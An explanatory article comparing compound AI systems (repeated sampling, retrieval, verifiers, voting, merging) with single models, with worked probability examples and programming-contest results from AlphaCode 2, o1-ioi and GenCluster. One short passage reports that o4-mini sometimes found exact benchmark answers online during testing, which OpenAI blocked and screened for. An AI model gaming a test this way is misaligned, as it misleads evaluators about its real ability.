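# Compound AI systems versus single models: evidence on performance, its sources and its durability

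## What is a compound AI system, and what is it compared with?

A compound AI system uses several interacting parts to do a task. It may call a language model many times, look up documents, run code, or check candidate answers before returning one. The alternative is to ask a single model once and use its answer. Since 2023, developers have often got better results in programming, mathematics and question answering from compound systems than from the models inside them. It is much less clear whether that lead will last as models improve, partly because people who report beating "the model" mean different things by the term.

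*The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues first published in February 2024 on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group, gives the usual definition. It defines a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks "using multiple interacting components", such as repeated model calls, retrievers and external tools. It defines a model as just a statistical model, such as a network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model answers by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again, and every prediction takes computation. Inference compute is the total computation used to answer a query, excluding training. A bare model is one call to one model, with no tools, retrieval, outside check or choosing among answers.

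The distinction between a model and a system is not always clear. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, base it on training. They count something as a single model if one training process shaped all its parts together and the parts exchange only internal representations. They apply this to the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some sections of a network (the "experts") are active for a given input. They call the result a single model if the gate that picks the experts was trained inside the same network, but a system if a separate gate distributes work among eight separately trained models. They also count a template that rewrites the user's question as a component, which would make nearly every chatbot on sale a system. Zaharia and colleagues' list starts with more substantial components,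 such as repeated calls, retrievers and tools.

### The parts

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts the common arrangements into eight patterns. Most systems combine some of the following parts.

- Repeated calls: the system draws many answers from a model instead of one, then votes or scores to pick among them. The cost rises with the number of answers.
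- A retriever searches a database or the web and places what it finds in the model's input, so that the answer can rest on facts missing from the training data. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- A code executor runs programs that the model has written and returns the output or the error message.
- A verifier accepts or rejects a candidate answer. It can be a test suite, a proof checker or another model, and these differ a lot in how far anyone should trust them.
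- A router sends each query to one model out of several, ideally a cheap one for easy queries. It commits before any answer exists, so a misjudged query goes to a model too weak for it. (A cascade starts with the cheap model and moves up only if the answer scores badly, which means paying for several models on hard queries.)
- An orchestrator divides the work among models and combines their results. It is often a model itself.

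Ordinary program code can fix the steps in a compound AI system, or the model can choose them. If the model chooses them, the system is an agent, which is a model in a loop that acts through tools, receives the result and selects its next action. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, carries out tool calls, stores the state of the task and checks outcomes. The model can only propose using a tool, and the system around it then executes the action and returns the result, as InfoQ (2026) explained in an article on OpenAI's agent tools.

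### One programming question, answered two ways

Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes the start and end times of a day's meetings and returns the smallest number of rooms they need. The request includes a sample case in which one meeting from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven need one room.

A bare model takes the request, generates a program token by token, and stops. Suppose the program treats a meeting that ends at ten as clashing with one that starts at ten. It would wrongly return two for the sample case, but nothing in the process runs the sample case, so the programmer finds the mistake later. The model makes only one attempt, though it might have got the program right on a second.

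A system could start by using a retriever to add the documentation for the project's calendar library to the prompt. The harness then calls the same model twenty times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and a code executor runs all twenty programs on the sample case. Suppose twelve crash or return the wrong count. The verifier, which here just compares the output with the expected one, rejects them. The other eight may still behave differently in situations the sample does not cover, such as a meeting of zero length, so the harness runs them on fresh inputs, groups the programs that behave alike, and submits one from the largest group.

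The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are the same in both cases. The system generates roughly twenty times as many output tokens and uses the results of running the programs, which the bare model could not get. AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, took broadly this approach, with up to a million candidate programs per problem.

### Why developers build them

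Zaharia and colleagues give four reasons for building compound systems. The first is that improving a system can cost less than training a better model. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Sampling many programs from the existing model and testing each might raise it to 80%. The essay cites AlphaCode as evidence that gains of this kind happen. Changing a system is also often much faster than waiting for a training run.

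Schiestle and Imbrie cite a related trade-off described by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Instead of raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion, a developer could raise the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 and get the same performance on that query. They add that heavy use can cancel out the saving. At 14 extra cents a query, the $9 billion saved on training would cover about 64 billion queries. That is plenty for rare, hard problems, but a service with a billion users could use it up in months.

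Another reason to build a compound system is that a model's knowledge ends with its training data, and a retriever can supply newer information. The retriever can also enforce permissions by fetching only the files that a particular user may see. Zaharia and colleagues also cite control and trust as reasons. Training influences a network's behaviour but can almost never guarantee that it will avoid a particular output, whereas a filter outside the network can block that output. Retrieval can also attach citations that readers can check.

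Their remaining reason is adjustable cost. A single model has a fixed price and level of quality, but applications differ in what they need. Code suggestions that appear as a person types have to be cheap, while many people who now pay a few cents for a model's attempt at a legal opinion would pay a few dollars for a correct one. Gravara and colleagues found that a small model running on local hardware solved 78% of the problems they tried from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rest needed models costing up to a hundred times more per query, so sending every problem to an expensive model would mean overpaying for most of them.

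Only the argument about cheap improvement implies that compound systems will score higher than single models. The others would hold even if a single model matched every system on every benchmark. For example, a hospital that must keep one patient's records out of another patient's answers needs a permission check outside the model, however good the model gets.

The control argument also makes the comparison matter beyond engineering. When a task passes through separate parts, a person can inspect what passes between them, and can restrict or replace one part without retraining the rest. Some people therefore hope that AI built this way will be easier to inspect and control than one large network. But developers tend to ship what works best, so this advantage will matter little in practice unless such systems can compete on performance. Separating the parts also does not guarantee safety.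 Zaharia and colleagues themselves mention research in which combining a chatbot with a content filter created unforeseen security risks.

They end by predicting that compound systems will remain "a leading paradigm even as models improve" and, more strongly, that these systems will remain the best way to maximise the quality and reliability of AI applications. The weaker prediction is very likely to hold, since permissions and fresh data alone would be enough to make retrievers necessary. The stronger one depends on new models arriving slowly or improving modestly for the money, something like the step from 30 to 35 in their illustration. Some of them also worked at Databricks, which sells software for building these systems. This is a reason to want measurements, though not to dismiss the argument.

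### The Gemini scores

Measurements can also mislead, as an example in the essay shows. When Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, it reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra was the first model to exceed the 89.8% that the exam's creators give for human experts. Google's product page listed the score beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote saying that the prompting techniques differed.

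GPT-4's 86.4% came from five-shot prompting, in which the input includes five solved questions and the model gives one answer. Gemini Ultra's figure came from sampling 32 answers to each question. With five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

*Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) describes the procedure, in which the model writes 32 chains of thought, each consisting of reasoning that ends in an answer. If enough of them agree, the system returns the majority answer. Otherwise, it returns the model's single most likely answer, produced without written reasoning. The team tuned the required level of agreement for each model on a separate set of questions. It also tested GPT-4 with the same procedure, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

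| Procedure on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One most likely answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the top row, while Gemini leads by 2.7 in the bottom row. The product page compared Gemini's bottom-row score with GPT-4's top-row score, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points.

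Sampling 32 chains of thought without the fallback rule raised Gemini's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%. The other five points of its gain came from the rule, which determines when to ignore the chains. GPT-4's entire gain came from the chains. A system's gain with one model therefore may not carry over to another.

### Three comparisons

Several questions are tangled together in those scores, and it helps to give each its own name.

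A same-model comparison keeps the model fixed and adds or removes the system around it. For example, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% alone and 90.0% with 32 samples. The difference measures what the surrounding parts contribute, but it includes any gain the developers could have got by using the extra computation another way.

A best-model comparison sets the system against the strongest single model available, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. A system of small models can easily beat each of its members and still trail one large model. In Gravara and colleagues' case studies in object detection, question answering and mathematics, the systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single model's accuracy while cutting cost by up to 71% and delay by up to 60%. Whether such a system is the better choice depends on how much the buyer values accuracy over cost and speed.

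A next-model comparison sets a system built on the current model against the next model used alone. In Zaharia and colleagues' illustration, the system wins 80% to 35%. If the next model had scored 85%, the system would have been useful only until that model came out, unless the same parts also raised the new model's score. Only a new same-model comparison, run on the new model, can show whether they do.

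Researchers can run any of these comparisons at a matched budget, with the same limit on tokens, calls or money for both sides. Google's launch comparison was not matched, because one side used 32 samples and the other used one.

### The moving baseline

Commenting on the Gemini launch, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wondered when users would be able to turn on many-sample answering in the product itself. A broader change since then has made the bare model harder to find.

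Zaharia and colleagues listed ChatGPT Plus among their compound systems because it joined a language model to a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator. Fourteen months later, OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and o4-mini, which could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, and presented them as models. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule rewards the successful attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make similar attempts more likely. A model trained this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers is called a reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that the two models use tools within that chain of thought, for instance by searching the web or running Python partway through. The user types one question and gets one answer, typically in under a minute.

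Programmers who build on these models get the same packaging. When OpenAI introduced its Responses API, which lets other software use its models, it promised that a single call could cover multiple tools and model turns. In OpenAI's current documentation, one line in a request to GPT-6 Astra turns on web search.

Some of what the system used to do has moved into the model's weights. Users once had to prompt a model to reason step by step, but OpenAI's o1 does so by default because it was trained to. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation. Other parts, such as the search engine and the Python interpreter, are still separate software run by a harness, though users no longer see them. By the 2024 definition, a reasoning model with search switched on is a compound AI system, whatever the product is called.

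The fact that a system beat one plain call to GPT-4 in 2023 does not show that it would beat a model that searches and runs code before it replies. When OpenAI announced o4-mini, it reported that the model scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a Python interpreter, but wrote that such results should not be compared with those of models without tools. A model that can browse the web also sometimes finds the exact answer to a test question online. OpenAI blocked sites where it had seen this happen, had a second model check every attempt for signs of it, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

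## Why can many calls and a checker beat one call?

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so two calls with the same question can return different answers. A system that makes many calls benefits from this if at least one answer is right and the system submits that one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the chance of success as the probability that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the probability that the system selects a correct candidate if one exists. Extra calls reliably raise the first probability but may not raise the second, which is what limits most of these systems.

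### Coverage

Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly with probability p, and each call is a fresh draw. One call fails with probability 1 − p, so k calls all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is right is called coverage, or pass@k:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single call is right 5% of the time, a hundred independent calls will include at least one right answer 99.4% of the time.

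Repeated calls help less than this on benchmarks, because the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has p = 0.10 on half the questions and no chance on the rest. The average is still 5%, but a hundred calls now cover only 50% of the questions. Iyengar gives a real example with 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves the average problem on 27% of its tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. At the measured rates, ten tries cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

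On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially as samples are added, but the average over a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the power law appears exactly when enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. Those problems are solved only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, so coverage keeps rising slowly.

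The standard measurements, now more than two years old, come from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that look weak today. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Repeated sampling helps only if each attempt has some chance of success, and the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved no CodeContests problems however many samples were drawn.

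They also tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that a repair must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. With five attempts per issue, it solved 29.6%, more than the 26.7% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved with one, and cost about a fifth as much.

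All of these figures measure coverage, though. An attempt counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's own grading tests, which a developer with a new bug would usually not have. On MATH, an attempt counted if its final answer was correct, so a lucky guess could count. Pythia-160M, a model far too small to do much mathematics, reached 57% coverage there with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found over 90% of them sound, but that model is better than Pythia-160M and the problems came from GSM8K, which is easier than MATH.

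### What a checker lets through

A real system needs some way to pick. Let a verifier accept a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is then right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, that answer is right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p is again 0.05, with t = 1 and f = 0.02, the checker is a good one that passes every right answer and catches 98% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.05 / 0.069, or 72%. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share, because it adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the same limit for a system that resamples until the checker accepts an answer. That system's accuracy is exactly the share of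 accepted answers that are right.

Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one. Iyengar's formula for the whole process multiplies the 72% by that chance, 1 − (1 − s)^k, where k is the number of samples and s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample, here 0.069.

| Samples | Coverage (perfect checker) | Success with f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
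| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% |

The flaw in the checker lowers the score by three points with ten samples and by 27 points with a hundred. A small trial can therefore make a checker look almost perfect.

Accepted answers are least reliable on hard questions. If p drops to 0.001, an answer that passes the same checker has only a 5% chance of being right, because there are many more wrong answers that could pass for each right one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern on mathematics problems when human experts re-marked answers that had passed a verifier. Problems that had needed more attempts had a larger share of false positives.

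A verifier can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and these errors have different consequences. If f is zero, every answer it accepts is right, and a low t only means drawing more samples. Proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a formal proof, have an f close to zero. But rejecting right answers does lower the success rate when there are few samples. Iyengar studied an agent repairing software on SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of GitHub issues, with a language model judging the repairs. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the repairs that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

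Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each benchmark has its original tests and a later, much more thorough set. They used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to check whether the programs that passed were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

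Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models' programs were less likely to be correct after passing the tests than GPT-4o's were before any test, so even unlimited samples would have left those models below GPT-4o's single-call accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also added a penalty for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even ignoring the cost of computation. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so a program that passes later is increasingly likely to be a false positive on a hard task.

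Most of this effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so writing better tests can raise the ceiling. That ceiling is specific to the pairing of model and checker.

Iyengar found that, among 17 models on HumanEval, the stronger models' wrong programs passed the original tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both this finding and that of Stroebl and colleagues can hold, because Iyengar measured f, the chance that a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose a weak model with f = 1.5% is right 10% of the time, and a strong model with f = 31% is right 90% of the time. By the formula above, with t = 1, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's rare mistakes are much harder to catch. So a verifier's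 error rate measured on one model does not carry over to another.

### Voting

Many questions have no test suite, and the usual substitute is a majority vote. The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost surely right. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

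Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability 0.8 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

| Calls | Accuracy where p = 0.8 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

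As the number of calls grows, voting becomes more likely to select the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. Overall accuracy falls towards 50%, the share of questions on which the most probable answer is right.

Accuracy peaks at five calls because the gains on easy questions shrink faster than the losses on hard ones. Two more votes can change a result only if a single vote decided it. As calls are added, such close votes become rare quickly on the easy questions, where the model strongly favors one answer, and more slowly on the hard ones, where its answers are almost evenly split. Going from three calls to five adds 4.6 points on the easy questions and loses 3.5 on the hard ones. Going from five to seven adds 2.5 and loses 2.8.

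Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out where the peak falls in this two-level case. If a share α of the questions is easy, with accuracy p₁, and the rest have accuracy p₂, the best number of calls is

K* = 2 · log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the example this gives 5.4, which rounds to five. For a different mixture, with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.1, Chen and colleagues found that adding votes lowered overall accuracy at first and then raised it, because the vote settles on wrong answers to the hard questions sooner than it settles on right answers to the easy ones.

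Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice. They had GPT-3.5 fact-check 500 claims, with four possible verdicts, and varied the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one of the claims that voting got wrong, the model chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote was almost certain to be wrong. With more than two options, the right answer can win with well under half the votes, as long as it is the most common one. Chen and colleagues could also predict the best number of calls from a small sample of questions.

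Voting also discards correct answers that appear in only a few samples. In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment, nearly every problem got at least one correct answer, but on the hard problems correct answers were a tiny minority of the samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose by more than 15 points. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods tested included voting and scoring by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers).

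### Is checking easier than answering?

A system can gain from using the same model to produce and check answers if the model is better at checking them than at producing them. There is good reason to expect this for reasoning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a solution to a path of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. Testing whether each step follows should be easier than finding a whole path that holds together.

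Checking each step as it is written can greatly reduce the number of tries a model needs. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. With a reliable checker after every step, the model can retry only the step that failed, so it needs about two tries per step, or twenty steps in all. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves more generally that a learned step-by-step verifier can turn a weak generator into one that is right with high probability. This gain depends on the checker judging each step correctly, and the evidence that checkers do so is mixed.

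Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time and a right one 93% of the time. Asking nine times and taking the majority did not help, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers to 53%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking nine verdicts per answer added 4.8 points when the system chose among 64 candidates.

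Combining different kinds of verifier does somewhat better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which merges the scores of many unreliable judges and reward models. The gap is the shortfall between the right answers a model generates and those the system identifies. Weaver narrowed it by 14.5% on average. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest Weaver score reached 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% with the judges. On GPQA it reached only 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict, so a selector that works on one task may not work on another.

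The argument about steps hardly applies to plain facts, because a question such as when a treaty was signed involves no chain of deductions to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that an earlier study of one model found no advantage for checking on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries. The paper attributes this to facts that were already well covered, not to a general absence of the gap between checking and generating. It also cites work on other kinds of task in which models generated better than they checked. For plain facts, a search engine or a database seems a safer checker than a second call to the same model.

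The benefit of a better verifier is also limited. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o's advantage over small open models as a verifier shrank on very easy and very hard problems, and when the answers came from stronger generators, whose mistakes both kinds of verifier missed.

### Where independence fails

For one fixed question and prompt, separate samples are independent draws, and the coverage formula is exact. Errors arise from assuming that p is the same for every question or that wrong answers will differ from one another. Across a benchmark, a model that fails once on a question is more likely than usual to fail on it again.

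*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of an entry in a Kaggle mathematics contest for AI, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. If N attempts have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts can count for more than 3.3. The entry's developers hoped to lower ρ by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It did not work.

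A majority vote can score lower than a single call when the runs share mistakes. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of one Gemini model scored 77.38 on questions about videos, while a plain single call scored 78.54. The model's mistakes, such as counting the same person twice across two shots, tended to occur in at least two of the three runs.

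Repeated checks have the same problem, since a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will probably accept it again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) simulated answers passing through five successive checks. If the checks had been independent, the first check's results would have implied 99.8% reliability at the end, but the actual figure was 95.3%, which means more than twenty times as many failures. The data were synthetic, so the result shows that the error can be this large but doesn't establish its usual size.

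How well voting works with reasoning models, which are now the normal choice, is less obvious. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Switching it on made wrong answers agree more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. That ought to make voting less effective, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with reasoning on or off.

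Althoubi also tried weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its answer. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority vote. Calling a different model is another way to try to make errors independent, though different models often fail on the same problems.

### Merging answers

Voting and checking both return an answer the model has already written, but a system can also merge several answers into a new one. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) ask when merging the outputs of copies of one model yields something no single prompt could have produced.

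They describe an output as a list of amounts, one for each good or bad characteristic it might have. A prompt works like a reward, and the model returns whatever output scores highest within a budget. Two things limit the designer. The model may be unable to produce one characteristic without another, and the reward can depend only on coarse features that combine characteristics. Their examples have three characteristics and two features, x₁ + q·x₃ and x₂ + q·x₃, where q sets how much the third characteristic counts. Merging can help in three ways.

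- Feasibility expansion gets round a limit on ability. Suppose x₃ is useful, but the model can produce it only with at least as much unwanted material in total (x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂). One prompt yields (1, 0, 1) and another (0, 1, 1). Keeping only what they share gives (0, 0, 1), which the model could not have produced. Two reading lists with different invented papers work like this if the system keeps only the titles on both.
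- Support expansion combines qualities that one prompt cannot obtain together. Suppose the designer wants half x₁ and half x₂, and q is 0.6. That mixture scores 0.5 on each feature, but spending the whole budget on x₃ scores 0.6 on each, so a prompt that rewards both features gets x₃. Asking for x₁ and x₂ in separate calls and averaging the results gives the desired mixture.
- Binding-set contraction removes extras that the reward encourages. Now q is 0.2, so the useful x₃ earns little, and the model adds as much unwanted x₁ or x₂ as it can. Its limit is that these cannot exceed x₃ in total. Two prompts again yield (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their overlap is again (0, 0, 1). The model was able to produce this output all along, but no prompt would have made it do so.

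Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a merger that does none of these things adds nothing, however crude or refined the prompts. The first always adds something, but the other two sometimes do not, and the paper gives stricter conditions that determine in every case whether a merger adds anything. If the model has no limits on its ability, keeping only the common part adds nothing, but blending can still help if prompts are blunt.

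In this theory, returning one of the original answers unchanged also adds nothing, because the model is assumed to give a fixed output for each prompt. The theory therefore leaves out the random variation between samples that lets repeated sampling increase coverage. A system that splits a report among several calls gains from a different source than one that draws a hundred programs and tests them.

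In the paper's experiments with GPT-4o-mini, whether merging helped depended on what the prompts could name. The goal was a list of papers divided between complexity theory and macroeconomics. When the prompts could name only "computer science theory" and "economics", merging the lists from two prompts gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest any single prompt came was 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics. When the prompt could name the two narrow topics directly, one call produced about half of each, so merging could not improve the result.

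## Do compound systems beat bare models at programming?

Compound systems beat bare models in programming contests, usually by a wide margin when the underlying model is the same. Contests suit sampling and checking unusually well because a problem statement normally includes an example or two of correct output, so a system can test its programs before submitting any. The organisers' hidden tests then determine which submissions are correct. The comparison is harder to judge for repairs to software that people already use, because a bare model that cannot open the files can barely attempt them.

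### A million programs per problem

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a design that many later contest entries adapted. DeepMind fine-tuned several versions of Gemini Pro on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human-written programs for them. For each new problem, these models wrote up to a million programs, with randomly varied settings to make the programs differ. The system ran them all on the public example and discarded the roughly 95% that failed.

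That still left around 50,000 programs, and the system could submit only ten. It ran them on new test inputs from a separate model, grouped them by behaviour, as in the meeting-room example, and kept the ten largest groups. From each group it submitted the program that a scoring model, another fine-tuned Gemini Pro, rated most likely to be correct.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would beat 85% of the people who entered those contests. It also needed only about 100 samples to match the original's results with a million. Much of that improvement presumably came from better models, since the two systems sampled and grouped programs in similar ways. DeepMind still considered AlphaCode 2 too expensive to run at scale.

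### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is split into subtasks, such as a version with small inputs that a slow program can handle. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 model further with reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a procedure for choosing which of the model's solutions to submit.

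1. The harness split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate problem statement for each, leaving out the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (The paper's account of the contest itself gives 10,000 per problem.)
3. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The harness collected 256 inputs per subtask, accepting an input if at least 75% of the checking programs passed it.
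4. The harness ran the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
5. It scored every program with a learned scoring function, and took off points for failing the public tests or making errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI had tuned the weights by simulating submissions on earlier olympiads.
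6. It took the subtasks in turn, hardest first, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. After solving a subtask, it used the result to screen programs for any broader subtask, rejecting those whose outputs disagreed on the part already solved.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random choices from the same programs would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, without any selection, the system scored 362, just above the gold-medal cutoff of about 360. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the harness failed to select most of them. Its clustering and scoring gained 57 of the 206 points between random choice and 10,000 submissions per problem.

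OpenAI also simulated Codeforces contests, where it could add the parts of the system one at a time. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, with higher numbers for stronger competitors.

| Entrant | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, model only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
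| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The selection procedure added 407 rating points, of which 285 came from the filter on public tests. The filter is by far the simplest part of the procedure, and a programmer could write it in an afternoon. The model in the "model only" row could already test and revise a program before answering, because OpenAI had trained o1 to run code while it reasons. It was therefore not quite a bare model, and the 407 points measure only what outside selection added to it.

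The newer o3 model beat the full o1-ioi system by 510 rating points without any contest-specific selection procedure. After the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI gave its problems to a later version of o3, which scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI used a crude selection rule, submitting the 50 programs out of 1,024 per problem on which the model had used the most computation. While reasoning, o3 sometimes checked a fast program by comparing its outputs with those of a slower, simpler one. o1-ioi's designers would have had to build this check by hand.

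OpenAI concluded that training had removed the need for hand-built selection. That is reasonable for the elaborate parts, but o3's olympiad score still came from a compound system, since it depended on drawing 1,024 samples, running code and applying a rule to choose among the samples. The comparison is also between a newer model in a simpler system and an older model in a more elaborate one. OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the old procedure, so we don't know how much a better system would have added to its score.

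### The same models with and without a system

OpenAI's models were closed, but researchers at NVIDIA have since run similar systems on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenCluster. It follows the o1-ioi method through the clustering step, generating 5,000 programs per subtask with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It then ranks the clusters in a tournament. A language model compares one program from each cluster with those representing ten randomly chosen others, judging which program in each pair is better. The system submits programs from the clusters with the most wins first.

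GenCluster scored 446.75 on the 2025 olympiad, above the gold cutoff of 438.3. Choosing 50 submissions at random from the same programs scored 300.10. Ranking the clusters by size did no better, at 299.87, although AlphaCode 2 had used size to decide which clusters to keep. On problems this hard, the largest cluster may well contain a common mistake, just as a majority vote may select one.

The gold medal required a lot of sampling as well as a good selection method. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster scored 332. Generating the full set of programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took as many again. The choice of model mattered too. Samadi and colleagues drew 5,000 programs per subtask from three other open models, and none would have reached gold even with unlimited submissions.

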